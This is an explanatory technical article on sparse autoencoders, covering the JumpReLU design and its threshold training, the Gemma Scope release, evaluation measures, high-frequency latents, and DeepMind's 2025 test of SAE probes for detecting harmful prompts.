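# JumpReLU sparse autoencoders and Gemma Scope, judged against later downstream tests

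## How sparse autoencoders work and how they were judged by mid-2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those numbers into parts a person can understand. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Interest in SAEs grew after two papers in autumn 2023, and by mid-2024 teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published improved designs. In July 2024 the DeepMind team introduced another design, the JumpReLU SAE, and in August it released more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs under the name Gemma Scope. Seven months later the same team tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, found that a much simpler method did better, and cut back its basic SAE research.

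### From neurons to a dictionary of directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each point inside the network. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. SAEs can work on the residual stream or on the output of a single component within a layer.

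Activations are hard to interpret one neuron (one coordinate of the activation vector) at a time, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, web requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

A common explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once. Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but warned that it was unclear how far the result extended to real networks.

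If the explanation is right, researchers should look for a dictionary with more directions than there are neurons, from which they can rebuild any activation using only a few directions. Sparsity makes this search possible because many combinations of directions from such a large dictionary add up to the same activation, and allowing only a few directions at a time rules most of them out.

Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. One entry, or latent, was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron matched it; the one whose activity tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in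 *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that such a dictionary could be useful even if the theory behind it turned out to be wrong.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list of latent values, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

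Here x is the original activation, a vector of n numbers, and f(x) is the list of M latent values, with M much larger than n. In the encoder, W_enc is an M × n matrix, b_enc is a vector of M offsets, and σ is the activation function, a fixed rule for transforming numbers that is distinct from the activation x. It sets many of the M values to zero and leaves none negative. In the decoder, x̂ is the reconstruction, W_dec is an n × M matrix, and b_dec is a vector of n offsets. Column i of W_dec, written d_i, is the direction for latent i. The reconstruction is therefore b_dec plus the sum of these directions, each weighted by its latent value.

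Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to make this loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. S is a sparsity penalty, some function that grows as more latents become active, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Nobody supplies labels or a list of concepts at any stage.

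The natural choice for S would be the number of active latents, known as L0. But standard training relies on gradients, which measure how the loss changes when a parameter moves slightly, and a count stays the same until it jumps. Early SAEs used the ReLU function for σ, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For S they substituted the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latent values and does respond to small changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) offered some theoretical support for this choice, citing earlier results in which an L1 penalty recovered the true features behind a dataset.

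Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every direction halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers prevented this by fixing each direction's length at one during training.

### Shrinkage, and two ways around it

The more serious trouble with L1 is that it depends on how large the active latents are as well as how many there are. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked through the simplest possible case. Take a one-dimensional activation that equals 1 when some feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the SAE give its single latent the value a whenever the feature is present. The loss on those occasions is

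(a − 1)² + λa = a² + (λ − 2)a + 1

which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE rebuilds a 1 as a half. A perfect reconstruction was available, and training moved away from it because a smaller value lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. The latent is still active, so nothing has been gained in sparsity.

For a feature of true size g, the same calculation gives g − λ/2, so the penalty subtracts the same amount whatever the feature's size, until nothing is left. With λ = 0.2, a feature of size 10 comes out as 9.9 and a feature of size 1 as 0.9, while a feature of size 0.05 disappears. Statisticians know this effect from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty. In practice, when Wright and Sharkey trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the reconstructions in every layer but the last were on average less than 90% as long as the originals.

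Two 2024 designs dealt with this differently. The Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues published in April, splits the encoder into a gate that determines which latents are active and a separate calculation that estimates their size. It applies the L1 penalty only to the gate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June) introduced the TopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. Its activation function keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero.

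Gated and TopK SAEs both reconstruct activations better than a ReLU SAE with the same number of active latents. Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents for comparable fidelity, though each training step took about 50% more computation. TopK lets the researcher fix L0 in advance, but it uses exactly K latents on every token, however simple or complicated the text. Gao and colleagues themselves thought this was probably not ideal.

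Shrinkage was only part of the problem with L1. When the Gated SAE team took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its directions and corrected only the sizes of its latents, the shrinkage went away but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. Gao and colleagues similarly recomputed the best sizes for the latents that a ReLU SAE had already selected, and closed only part of the gap to TopK. The most likely explanation is that SAEs trained with L1 also learn worse directions and select worse latents, which rescaling cannot fix. The new designs use a cut-off to decide which latents are active, separately from estimating their size. JumpReLU also does this, with a learned threshold for each latent.

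### How researchers ranked the designs

L0, averaged over many tokens, became the standard measure of sparsity. Reconstruction fidelity had two main measures. One was the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. FVU is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than guessing the mean.

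FVU counts all errors of the same size equally, though some affect the model's output much more than others. Delta LM loss is meant to capture this difference by measuring how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation partway through the network. A value of zero means the replacement made the predictions no worse.

These numbers are hard to judge in absolute terms. Earlier papers had often reported the share of the loss "recovered" compared with setting the activation to zero, but zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, scored 98.2% on this measure. Yet Gao and colleagues estimated that, with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

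Increasing an SAE's sparsity reduces its fidelity, so testing a single SAE reveals little about a design. Researchers instead train several SAEs with the same number of latents but different values of λ or K, and plot each as a point with L0 on the horizontal axis and delta LM loss on the vertical axis. The points form a curve that slopes down to the right, because the loss increases less when more latents are active. Points closer to the bottom left corner are better. If one design's curve lies below another's along its whole length, the first design reconstructs better at every level of sparsity, and researchers call it a Pareto improvement. Most claims of progress in SAE design in 2024 were based on this comparison.

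Neither axis measures whether a person can make sense of the latents, so researchers also used two kinds of rating. In the Gated SAE study, people read the passages that most activated a latent, without knowing which design it came from, and answered yes, no or maybe to whether it had an explanation. Answers were scored from 0 for no to 2 for yes. Across 342 latents, those from Gated SAEs scored 0.13 points higher on average than those from the older kind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The team concluded only that the two were comparable.

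Automated ratings use a language model instead of human raters. In one prompt, the model describes a latent based on passages where it is active. In another, it uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This method scales to thousands of latents, but it can score overly broad descriptions too highly. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every instance of "stop" still scored highly.

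These comparisons rested on the assumption that an SAE design with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and latents no harder to interpret, would also be a more useful tool. This was reasonable, since an analysis built on a reconstruction cannot find what the reconstruction has left out, and nobody can follow an explanation with thousands of active parts. But the people building SAEs knew that the assumption was unproven. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working and had found nothing satisfactory. Gao and colleagues gave an extreme counterexample: with an unlimited dictionary, an SAE could assign a separate latent to every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction with one active latent per token but explain nothing. *Jumping Ahead*, the JumpReLU paper by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024),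 concedes that it is unclear how well the interpretability ratings track an SAE's usefulness in practice.

### Probes, and testing them on unfamiliar data

Researchers can check the assumption by giving SAEs a downstream task, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and seeing whether SAEs beat other methods at it. Many of the later tests use classification. Suppose a company wants to know when a user is asking its chatbot for something harmful. It collects a thousand requests, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves an activation x for each.

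A linear probe is the simplest classifier to train on these activations. It computes a score w·x + b, where the weights w (one for each coordinate of x) and the offset b are learned from the labelled examples. A higher score means the request is more likely to be harmful. An SAE probe does the same with the latent values f(x) in place of x, but it is usually limited to a few latents. A k-sparse probe uses k latents, and a 1-sparse probe uses only one, in the hope that a single latent already represents harmful requests. The SAE learns its latents without labels, and the researcher uses labels only to pick latents and set their weights.

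Researchers often compare probes using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a cutoff between harmful and harmless scores, but anyone who deploys the probe will have to choose one.

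A high AUROC can mislead if the test data resemble the training data too closely. Suppose the harmless requests came from a source where most requests end in a bracket. A probe could learn to detect brackets instead of harm and still do very well on further requests from the same sources. On requests from elsewhere, where brackets are equally common in both groups, its AUROC would drop to about 0.5. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran DeepMind's test of March 2025, found formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, including final brackets, and had to remove them.

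Researchers were therefore interested in out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, in which the test data differ in kind from the training data, for instance because they come from other sources or contain new tricks for getting past a model's refusals. On familiar data, a linear probe should do better than a probe restricted to a few latents, since it can use every coordinate of the activation and all its weights are fitted to the labels. But that freedom also lets it pick up many faint accidental cues at once. A probe restricted to a few latents can use fewer of these cues, and if the latents match the concepts the model uses, it should hold up better when the data change.

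## The JumpReLU method and its results, July 2024

An SAE's encoder computes one number for each latent, called the pre-activation, before applying the activation function. For latent i it is π_i(x), the i-th entry of W_enc x + b_enc. This number has to indicate both whether a feature is present and how strongly. But when the feature is absent, the pre-activation is often slightly above zero, and ReLU lets every positive number through.

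JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ, which is always positive:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z · H(z − θ)

H is the step function, equal to 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. JumpReLU therefore leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above θ and sets it to zero if it is below.

Suppose a latent's correct values on three tokens are 2.0, 0 and 0, but its pre-activations are 2.0, 0.4 and 0.3. Three encoders would treat these pre-activations as follows.

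| Encoder | Latent values | Tokens on which it is active | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.4, 0.3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| ReLU with the offset lowered by 0.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | 2.0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Plain ReLU keeps two false positives. Lowering the offset removes them but also reduces the one correct value by 0.5, the same kind of shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. JumpReLU removes the false positives and leaves the correct value unchanged.

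Erichson, Yao and Mahoney named the JumpReLU function in 2019, in work on defending networks against adversarial attacks. A Gated SAE whose two encoder calculations share their weights computes the same function. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a way to train the thresholds while penalising L0 directly.

### Why the threshold gets no gradient

The JumpReLU loss is the usual squared error plus a charge of λ for every active latent:

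L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀ = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i H(π_i(x) − θ_i)

The penalty is the same for every nonzero latent value, so training can't lower it by merely shrinking values. But the threshold θ appears only inside step functions. If a latent has a pre-activation of 0.4 on some token and a threshold of 0.5, moving the threshold to 0.49 or 0.51 leaves the latent off and the loss unchanged. The loss changes only when the threshold crosses 0.4, where it jumps. Its slope with respect to θ is zero everywhere else, so ordinary gradient training would leave θ at its starting value.

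The L0 term provides no gradient to the encoder and decoder weights either, but this does little harm. As in a TopK SAE, those weights are trained only for reconstruction, and a separate mechanism, here the threshold, controls sparsity.

### The gradient of the expected loss

The way out is to consider the expected loss, meaning the average over all the activations in the training distribution. Among very many tokens, some have pre-activations just above any given threshold. A small rise in θ turns the latent off on a few of them, and a slightly larger rise turns it off on a few more. The average loss therefore changes smoothly even though the loss on each token jumps. Its slope is

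∂E[L] / ∂θ_i = (E[I_i | π_i = θ_i] − λ) · p_i(θ_i)

The last factor, p_i(θ_i), is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which determines how many tokens a small move affects. The bracket gives the effect on each of those tokens. I_i is the squared error that the latent saves by being active there. If r is the part of x that the other latents and the decoder's offset leave unexplained, the error is ‖r‖² with latent i off and ‖r − θ_i d_i‖² with it on, so

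I_i = 2θ_i d_i·r − θ_i²‖d_i‖²

Turning the latent off gives up this reduction in error but removes the penalty λ. Suppose a barely active latent reduces the error by 0.0002 on average and λ is 0.0006. Turning it off raises the error by 0.0002 and cuts the penalty by 0.0006, so the loss falls by 0.0004 per affected token and training raises the threshold. If the latent reduced the error by 0.001 instead, training would lower the threshold. The two effects balance when a barely active latent reduces the error by λ on average.

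In the ideal case, r is exactly θ_i d_i and the direction d_i has length one, so the latent reduces the error by θ_i². The threshold then settles at √λ, or about 0.024 for λ = 0.0006. A false positive adds error, so a latent with many false positives ends up with a higher threshold.

### Estimating it from a batch

Training sees a batch of 4,096 activations at a time, and hardly any pre-activation in a batch will equal the threshold exactly. The team therefore uses the ones that come close, inside a window of width ε centred on θ_i:

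(1 / Nε) Σ_α (I_i(x_α) − λ) · K((π_i(x_α) − θ_i) / ε)

N is the batch size, α indexes the activations in the batch, and K is the kernel, which is 1 inside the window and 0 outside. With ε = 0.001, suppose three of the 4,096 pre-activations fall in the window and the latent saves 0.0002 on each. The estimated gradient is then 3 × (0.0002 − 0.0006) / 4.096, or about −0.0003. Training moves the threshold in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the threshold rises.

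The training code gets this sum indirectly. The SAE runs with the real jump, but when the software works backwards through the calculation to find gradients, it uses an invented slope in place of the true one. Inside the window, the slope with respect to θ is −1/ε for the step function and −θ/ε for JumpReLU. Both are zero outside it. This substitution is called a straight-through estimator, an old technique that people often use only because it works. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that with these two slopes, the batch average of the gradient equals the sum above.

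The proof also shows how ε, the width of the window, affects the estimate. If the window is too wide, it includes tokens far from the threshold, where the latent may save much more or much less than it does at the threshold, which biases the estimate. If it is too narrow, most batches have few or no tokens in the window, and the estimate is mostly noise. The team tried several widths and found that 0.001 worked across models and layers, provided it first rescaled the activations to a mean squared length of one, but it suspected there were more principled ways to choose the width. The shape of the kernel made little difference.

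With the standard loss, λ sets the number of active latents (L0) only indirectly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls this a major drawback compared with TopK, because reaching a chosen L0 takes a lot of trial and error. However, the July 2024 paper had already reported that replacing the penalty with λ(‖f(x)‖₀ / L0_target − 1)² produced SAEs close to the chosen L0, with a similar trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, on the one layer tested.

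### The comparison with Gated and TopK SAEs

The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B, an open Google language model with nine billion parameters. The team trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the outputs of the MLPs (the blocks in each layer that process one token at a time) after layers 9, 20 and 31. At each of these nine places, it trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs at a range of sparsity levels, each on 8 billion tokens. It then measured delta LM loss and FVU on about two million tokens.

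The comparison with Gated and TopK SAEs was fair. Some Gated SAEs used the original loss, and others used a newer L1 penalty that does not depend on how the SAE is scaled. The TopK SAEs included the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues recommend for reviving unused latents.

At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs and at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs, often slightly more so. The paper plots these gaps as curves and doesn't give an average. The team described the gains modestly, calling the method "(narrowly) state of the art" in its announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*. JumpReLU was also more efficient to train, because TopK has to partly sort the latents on every token, while JumpReLU compares each pre-activation with its own threshold.

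The new penalty seems to account for much of the gain over Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan later told readers that, as he recalled, replacing the L0 penalty with L1 gave worse curves, not significantly better than those of Gated SAEs. The opposite test, using the L0 penalty with ReLU, is impossible in this set-up because ReLU has no threshold to train.

All the published results came from a single language model, though the team mentioned similar preliminary findings on the Pythia models. Within five months, there was evidence that JumpReLU's narrow lead did not carry over to other models. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the number of active latents across a batch instead of on every token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), it beat JumpReLU on both fidelity measures at every sparsity level on GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction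 error throughout, but it did less damage to the model's predictions than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents.

Later teams still relied on the July 2024 ranking. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, used JumpReLU as its main method partly because earlier work had found it a slight Pareto improvement.

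### Were the latents as easy to interpret?

The team ran interpretability ratings both by people and by a language model. For the human ratings, it picked 81 SAEs, three of each design at each of the nine places, with L0 close to 20, 75 and 150. Five people each rated one latent from every SAE, much as in the Gated SAE study. They looked at passages that activated the latent, weakly as well as strongly, and judged whether it mostly had a single meaning.

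The three designs received similar ratings, which rules out a large difference between them but not a small one. Each design had 135 of the 405 ratings, so if about half the answers were yes, the true share could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower.

The automated check was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, explained the latents and predicted their values. The mean correlation between predicted and real values was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but this difference was much smaller than the variation among latents of the same design.

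Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, so a high correlation does not show that an explanation works on new text. Latents from a JumpReLU SAE with random weights did markedly worse than those from trained SAEs, but their average correlation was still clearly above zero. A modest positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that a latent represents a concept.

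Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU "a mild improvement" on existing methods, based on its fidelity, interpretability and more efficient training. They were unsure how well the ratings tracked usefulness, so they asked for tests closer to real applications, such as tracing a model's computations or controlling its behaviour.

### High-frequency latents

The main flaw the team reported was that some latents were active on more than 10% of tokens. These high-frequency latents tended to be less interpretable than others, since so many tokens rarely have one obvious thing in common. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more of these latents than Gated SAEs.

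High-frequency latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of 131,000 latents. But because they are active so often, they take up a large share of any analysis. If 75 latents were each active on 20% of tokens, they would supply an average of 15 active latents per token, in SAEs where the average total (L0) was below 100. The interpretability checks could hardly detect them, because a random sample of 1,000 latents contains fewer than one high-frequency latent on average.

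The problem was occasionally far worse in later SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model in which about 10% of the latents were active on more than 90% of inputs. This was the most extreme case in a large collection, where the typical share of such latents was 0.02% to 0.04%.

The cause is the L0 penalty. Averaged over many tokens, L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, the share of tokens on which each latent is active. For a fixed number of latents, the penalty therefore controls only the mean rate. Ten latents that are each active on 1% of tokens contribute 0.1 to L0. One latent active on 9.1% of tokens and nine each active on 0.1% contribute the same amount. If the second arrangement reconstructs slightly better, training will favour it.

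In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a modified penalty that separates the two cases. With r_i as the firing rate of latent i, it has the form

λ Σ_i r_i (1 + r_i / r₀)

The constant r₀ is the activation rate at which the extra penalty equals the ordinary one. With r₀ at 10%, and ignoring λ, the total penalty is now 0.11 for the ten equal latents and about 0.18 for the unequal ones. The penalty barely changes for rare latents but becomes six times as large for a latent active on half of all tokens. JumpReLU is easy to change in this way because its sparsity comes from a penalty, whereas a TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to modify.

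The team tested the quadratic-frequency penalty on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed nearly all the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the distribution much as it was. Reconstruction became slightly worse at a given L0, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. This is some evidence against the suspicion, raised in the original paper, that JumpReLU might lose its lead over Gated SAEs without its high-frequency latents.

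The effect on interpretability was less clear. The unweighted average of interpretability scores across latents showed no consistent pattern. The team preferred to weight each latent's score by how often it fires, so that a frequent latent nobody can interpret counts for more than a rare one. With this weighting, the new penalty usually did better than the standard one, though Gated SAEs seemed best when few latents were active.

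Smith and colleagues did not claim to have solved the problem. The penalty might split one uninterpretable latent into several rarer, equally uninterpretable ones, which would improve the histogram of firing rates without making the SAE easier to understand. They had not tested the new SAEs on downstream tasks. They also doubted that removing high-frequency latents was desirable, since some might represent something real.

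Three months later, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) reported evidence for that last possibility in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a paper that Rajamanoharan co-wrote. They erased the directions of the high-frequency latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no high-frequency latents, although it should have developed its own if they were a by-product of training. Erasing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect.

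Many of the high-frequency latents came in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Latent values cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs represented quantities that a language model plausibly needs on every token, such as the current token's distance from the start of the sentence. Another pair closely tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token.

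This makes a penalty on frequency look riskier, because splitting a signal that is always present would move the SAE further from what the model computes. But the latents are not necessarily good units of explanation. Sun and colleagues could account for fewer than half of them and thought some might be noisy mixtures of rarer features. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version, reports that these latents covered the same space in SAEs trained from different random starting points, but that the individual latents differed. DeepMind still chose to suppress high-frequency latents in its next set of SAEs, using a secondary penalty described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

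## Gemma Scope and DeepMind's own downstream test, August 2024 to March 2025

Few groups outside the largest AI companies could afford to train SAEs on every layer of a modern language model. Most earlier work covered very small models or a single layer of a larger model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The set also includes SAEs for the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model and three of the chat version of 9B.

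The release contains more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting the versions of each at different sparsity levels. Their dictionaries range from about 16,000 to about a million latents, and each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, because storing them for weeks typically cost less than a tenth as much as rerunning the language model.

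The chat-model SAEs had a limitation that mattered later. The team trained them on ordinary documents wrapped in the chat format, not on conversations.

Lieberum and colleagues noted that researchers had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Their list of open problems included using SAEs on real-world tasks, "compared to fair baselines". The first task they named was detecting or fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

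### A correction to the reconstruction figures

Language models produce a few extremely large activation values, mostly on particular tokens such as the start-of-text token. These values can make one direction account for most of the variance in the activations. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a low FVU even if it reconstructs everything else badly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that left 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

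They then recalculated FVU for 24 Gemma Scope SAEs on the same tokens, leaving out the error and variance along the dominant direction. FVU rose by 4% to 6% at four of the six layers they checked, by 25% at layer 12 of the 2B model, and by 56% at layer 21 of the 9B model, where one SAE went from 0.175 to 0.272. The effect is small at most layers partly because Gemma Scope leaves out the start token. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, excluding such special tokens cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from about 77% to 15%.

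The correction barely affects comparisons between SAEs at the same layer. If a direction holds a share w of the variance and an SAE rebuilds it almost exactly, excluding that direction from the calculation multiplies the SAE's FVU by about 1/(1 − w). FVU rose by the same factor, 1.555, for all four SAEs at layer 21, which implies that w is about 36%. JumpReLU's narrow lead over other designs therefore doesn't depend on this problem, as long as the other designs also rebuild the dominant direction well. FVU comparisons are less reliable between layers, or with the later Gemma Scope 2, where the median factor was 2.1.

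### The harmful-intent test

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test of the kind the open-problems list had asked for. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with a task as hard as recognising a deceptive model, they should already help with an easier one. They wanted a task with a measurable outcome that other people cared about and on which SAEs might outperform other methods. They chose to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, whether or not the model refused.

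The team expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, each with its own latent or small group of latents. If so, a sparse probe should generalize better than a linear probe to unfamiliar prompts.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing model safety, with harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The team disguised some of the harmful requests and put some harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. The OOD set used different sources, disguises and harmless tasks, and included prompts that models often refuse by mistake. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 OOD examples.

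All the probes used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model. A prompt has many tokens, so the team either took the highest value across the whole prompt or used only the token that ends the user's turn, and the two methods worked about equally well. For the k-sparse probes, the team either chose the latents whose average values differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts or selected them using a regression with an L1 penalty. The selection method also made little difference.

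| Probe | Familiar data (AUROC) | OOD data (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 1.0 in training, 1.0 in validation | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Clearly worse, even on the training set | Worse, though the best latent sometimes came close after fine-tuning |
| k-sparse SAE probe, k about 20 | Near perfect | Worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 to 0.002 below the linear probe on activations | 0.048 below it, or 0.039 after fine-tuning |

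Five latents closed most of the gap to the linear probe, but part of it remained on the out-of-distribution data, where the team had expected sparse probes to perform best.

The first results disappointed the team, which suspected that SAEs trained without conversations had missed concepts specific to chat. It fine-tuned them on conversations generated by the chat model to make the comparison fairer, and also trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data. Both approaches helped by similar amounts, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference, nor did resetting some latents so they could learn something new. The team thought its measurements might be too noisy to show small effects.

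### What the reconstruction had lost

The last row of the table is the most informative about the SAEs themselves. A linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ can use every coordinate, so the limit on the number of latents cannot explain why it did worse than the ordinary linear probe. With perfect reconstruction, the two probes would have performed equally well. The probe on x̂ had an OOD AUROC of about 0.951, so it misranked about one pair of prompts in twenty, compared with one in a thousand for the ordinary probe.

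Scores on familiar data hardly changed, so the reconstruction still contained enough information to separate harmful from harmless prompts there. But it had lost information that generalizes to new kinds of prompt, or at least made that information harder for a probe to find. Training a second probe on reconstructions of the OOD prompts would help show which, but the team did not report doing this.

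SAE training does little to preserve such evidence. A direction that accounts for a tiny share of the variance may be very useful to a classifier, but reconstructing it may reduce the error too little to offset the sparsity penalty. Neither standard measure of fidelity would necessarily show the loss. FVU gives such a direction little weight. Delta LM loss would hardly change if the SAE lost features that have little effect on next-token prediction, and Lieberum and colleagues had suggested that chat training adds some features of this kind.

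### Four possible explanations

The k-sparse probes did almost perfectly on validation prompts they had not trained on, so overfitting to noise in the training sample cannot explain the OOD gap. These probes must have relied more than the linear probe did on cues that predicted harm only in the training sources. Smith and colleagues suggested four different explanations for the gap.

| Possible reason | What it would put in doubt |
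|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect SAE | SAEs in general, if they cannot isolate concepts people need; or the task, if "harmful" is a fuzzy label that depends on who applies it |
| The latents do not represent the relevant concepts cleanly | These SAEs |
| The dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions | These SAEs |
| Accidental cues have latents as good as those for the real concepts | The idea that a sparse probe will favour the real concepts |

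The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Its results give some support to the two in which these particular SAEs are at fault, since fine-tuning helped and the reconstruction had lost useful information. A fuzzy label is a less convincing explanation, because a single direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even on prompts from new sources. If accidental cues were the problem, removing the latents that track them might help, but the team had already removed many such cues from the data.

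### The latents as a way to check data

The team had used the SAEs to find those cues. It listed the latents whose average values differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, then looked at the text that activated them. One of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless Alpaca prompts included questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions.

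Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned some of the same cues otherwise and done worse on the OOD set. The SAEs made worse classifiers, but they were useful for preparing the data, so the comparison understates what they contributed, as the team acknowledged.

It is less clear that finding such cues requires an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found them about as well with simpler methods. One convenience of SAEs is that researchers can look for the fault in the data with SAEs for a small open model, then use the cleaned data to train a probe on a larger model that has no SAEs.

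### Was the linear probe bound to win?

One commenter on the post objected that the test was unfair because the linear probe learns from labels for the exact concept the researchers named, while the SAE learns without labels and its latents contain less information than the original activations. The SAE may also have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the benchmarks. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse.

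The objection is largely right about familiar data, where the team expected the linear probe to win. It is weaker for OOD data, where restricting a probe can help. An SAE probe is also more than a restricted linear probe, because a latent's threshold lets it ignore weak traces of a concept, which a linear score cannot do. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues attributed this advantage to taking each latent's highest value across the prompt before training the classifier.

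The conditions of this test favoured the linear probe, which had thousands of labelled examples that the team had cleaned. The linear probe also scored 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set, so an SAE probe had almost no room to do better. The test also provides little evidence about problems for which nobody has labels.

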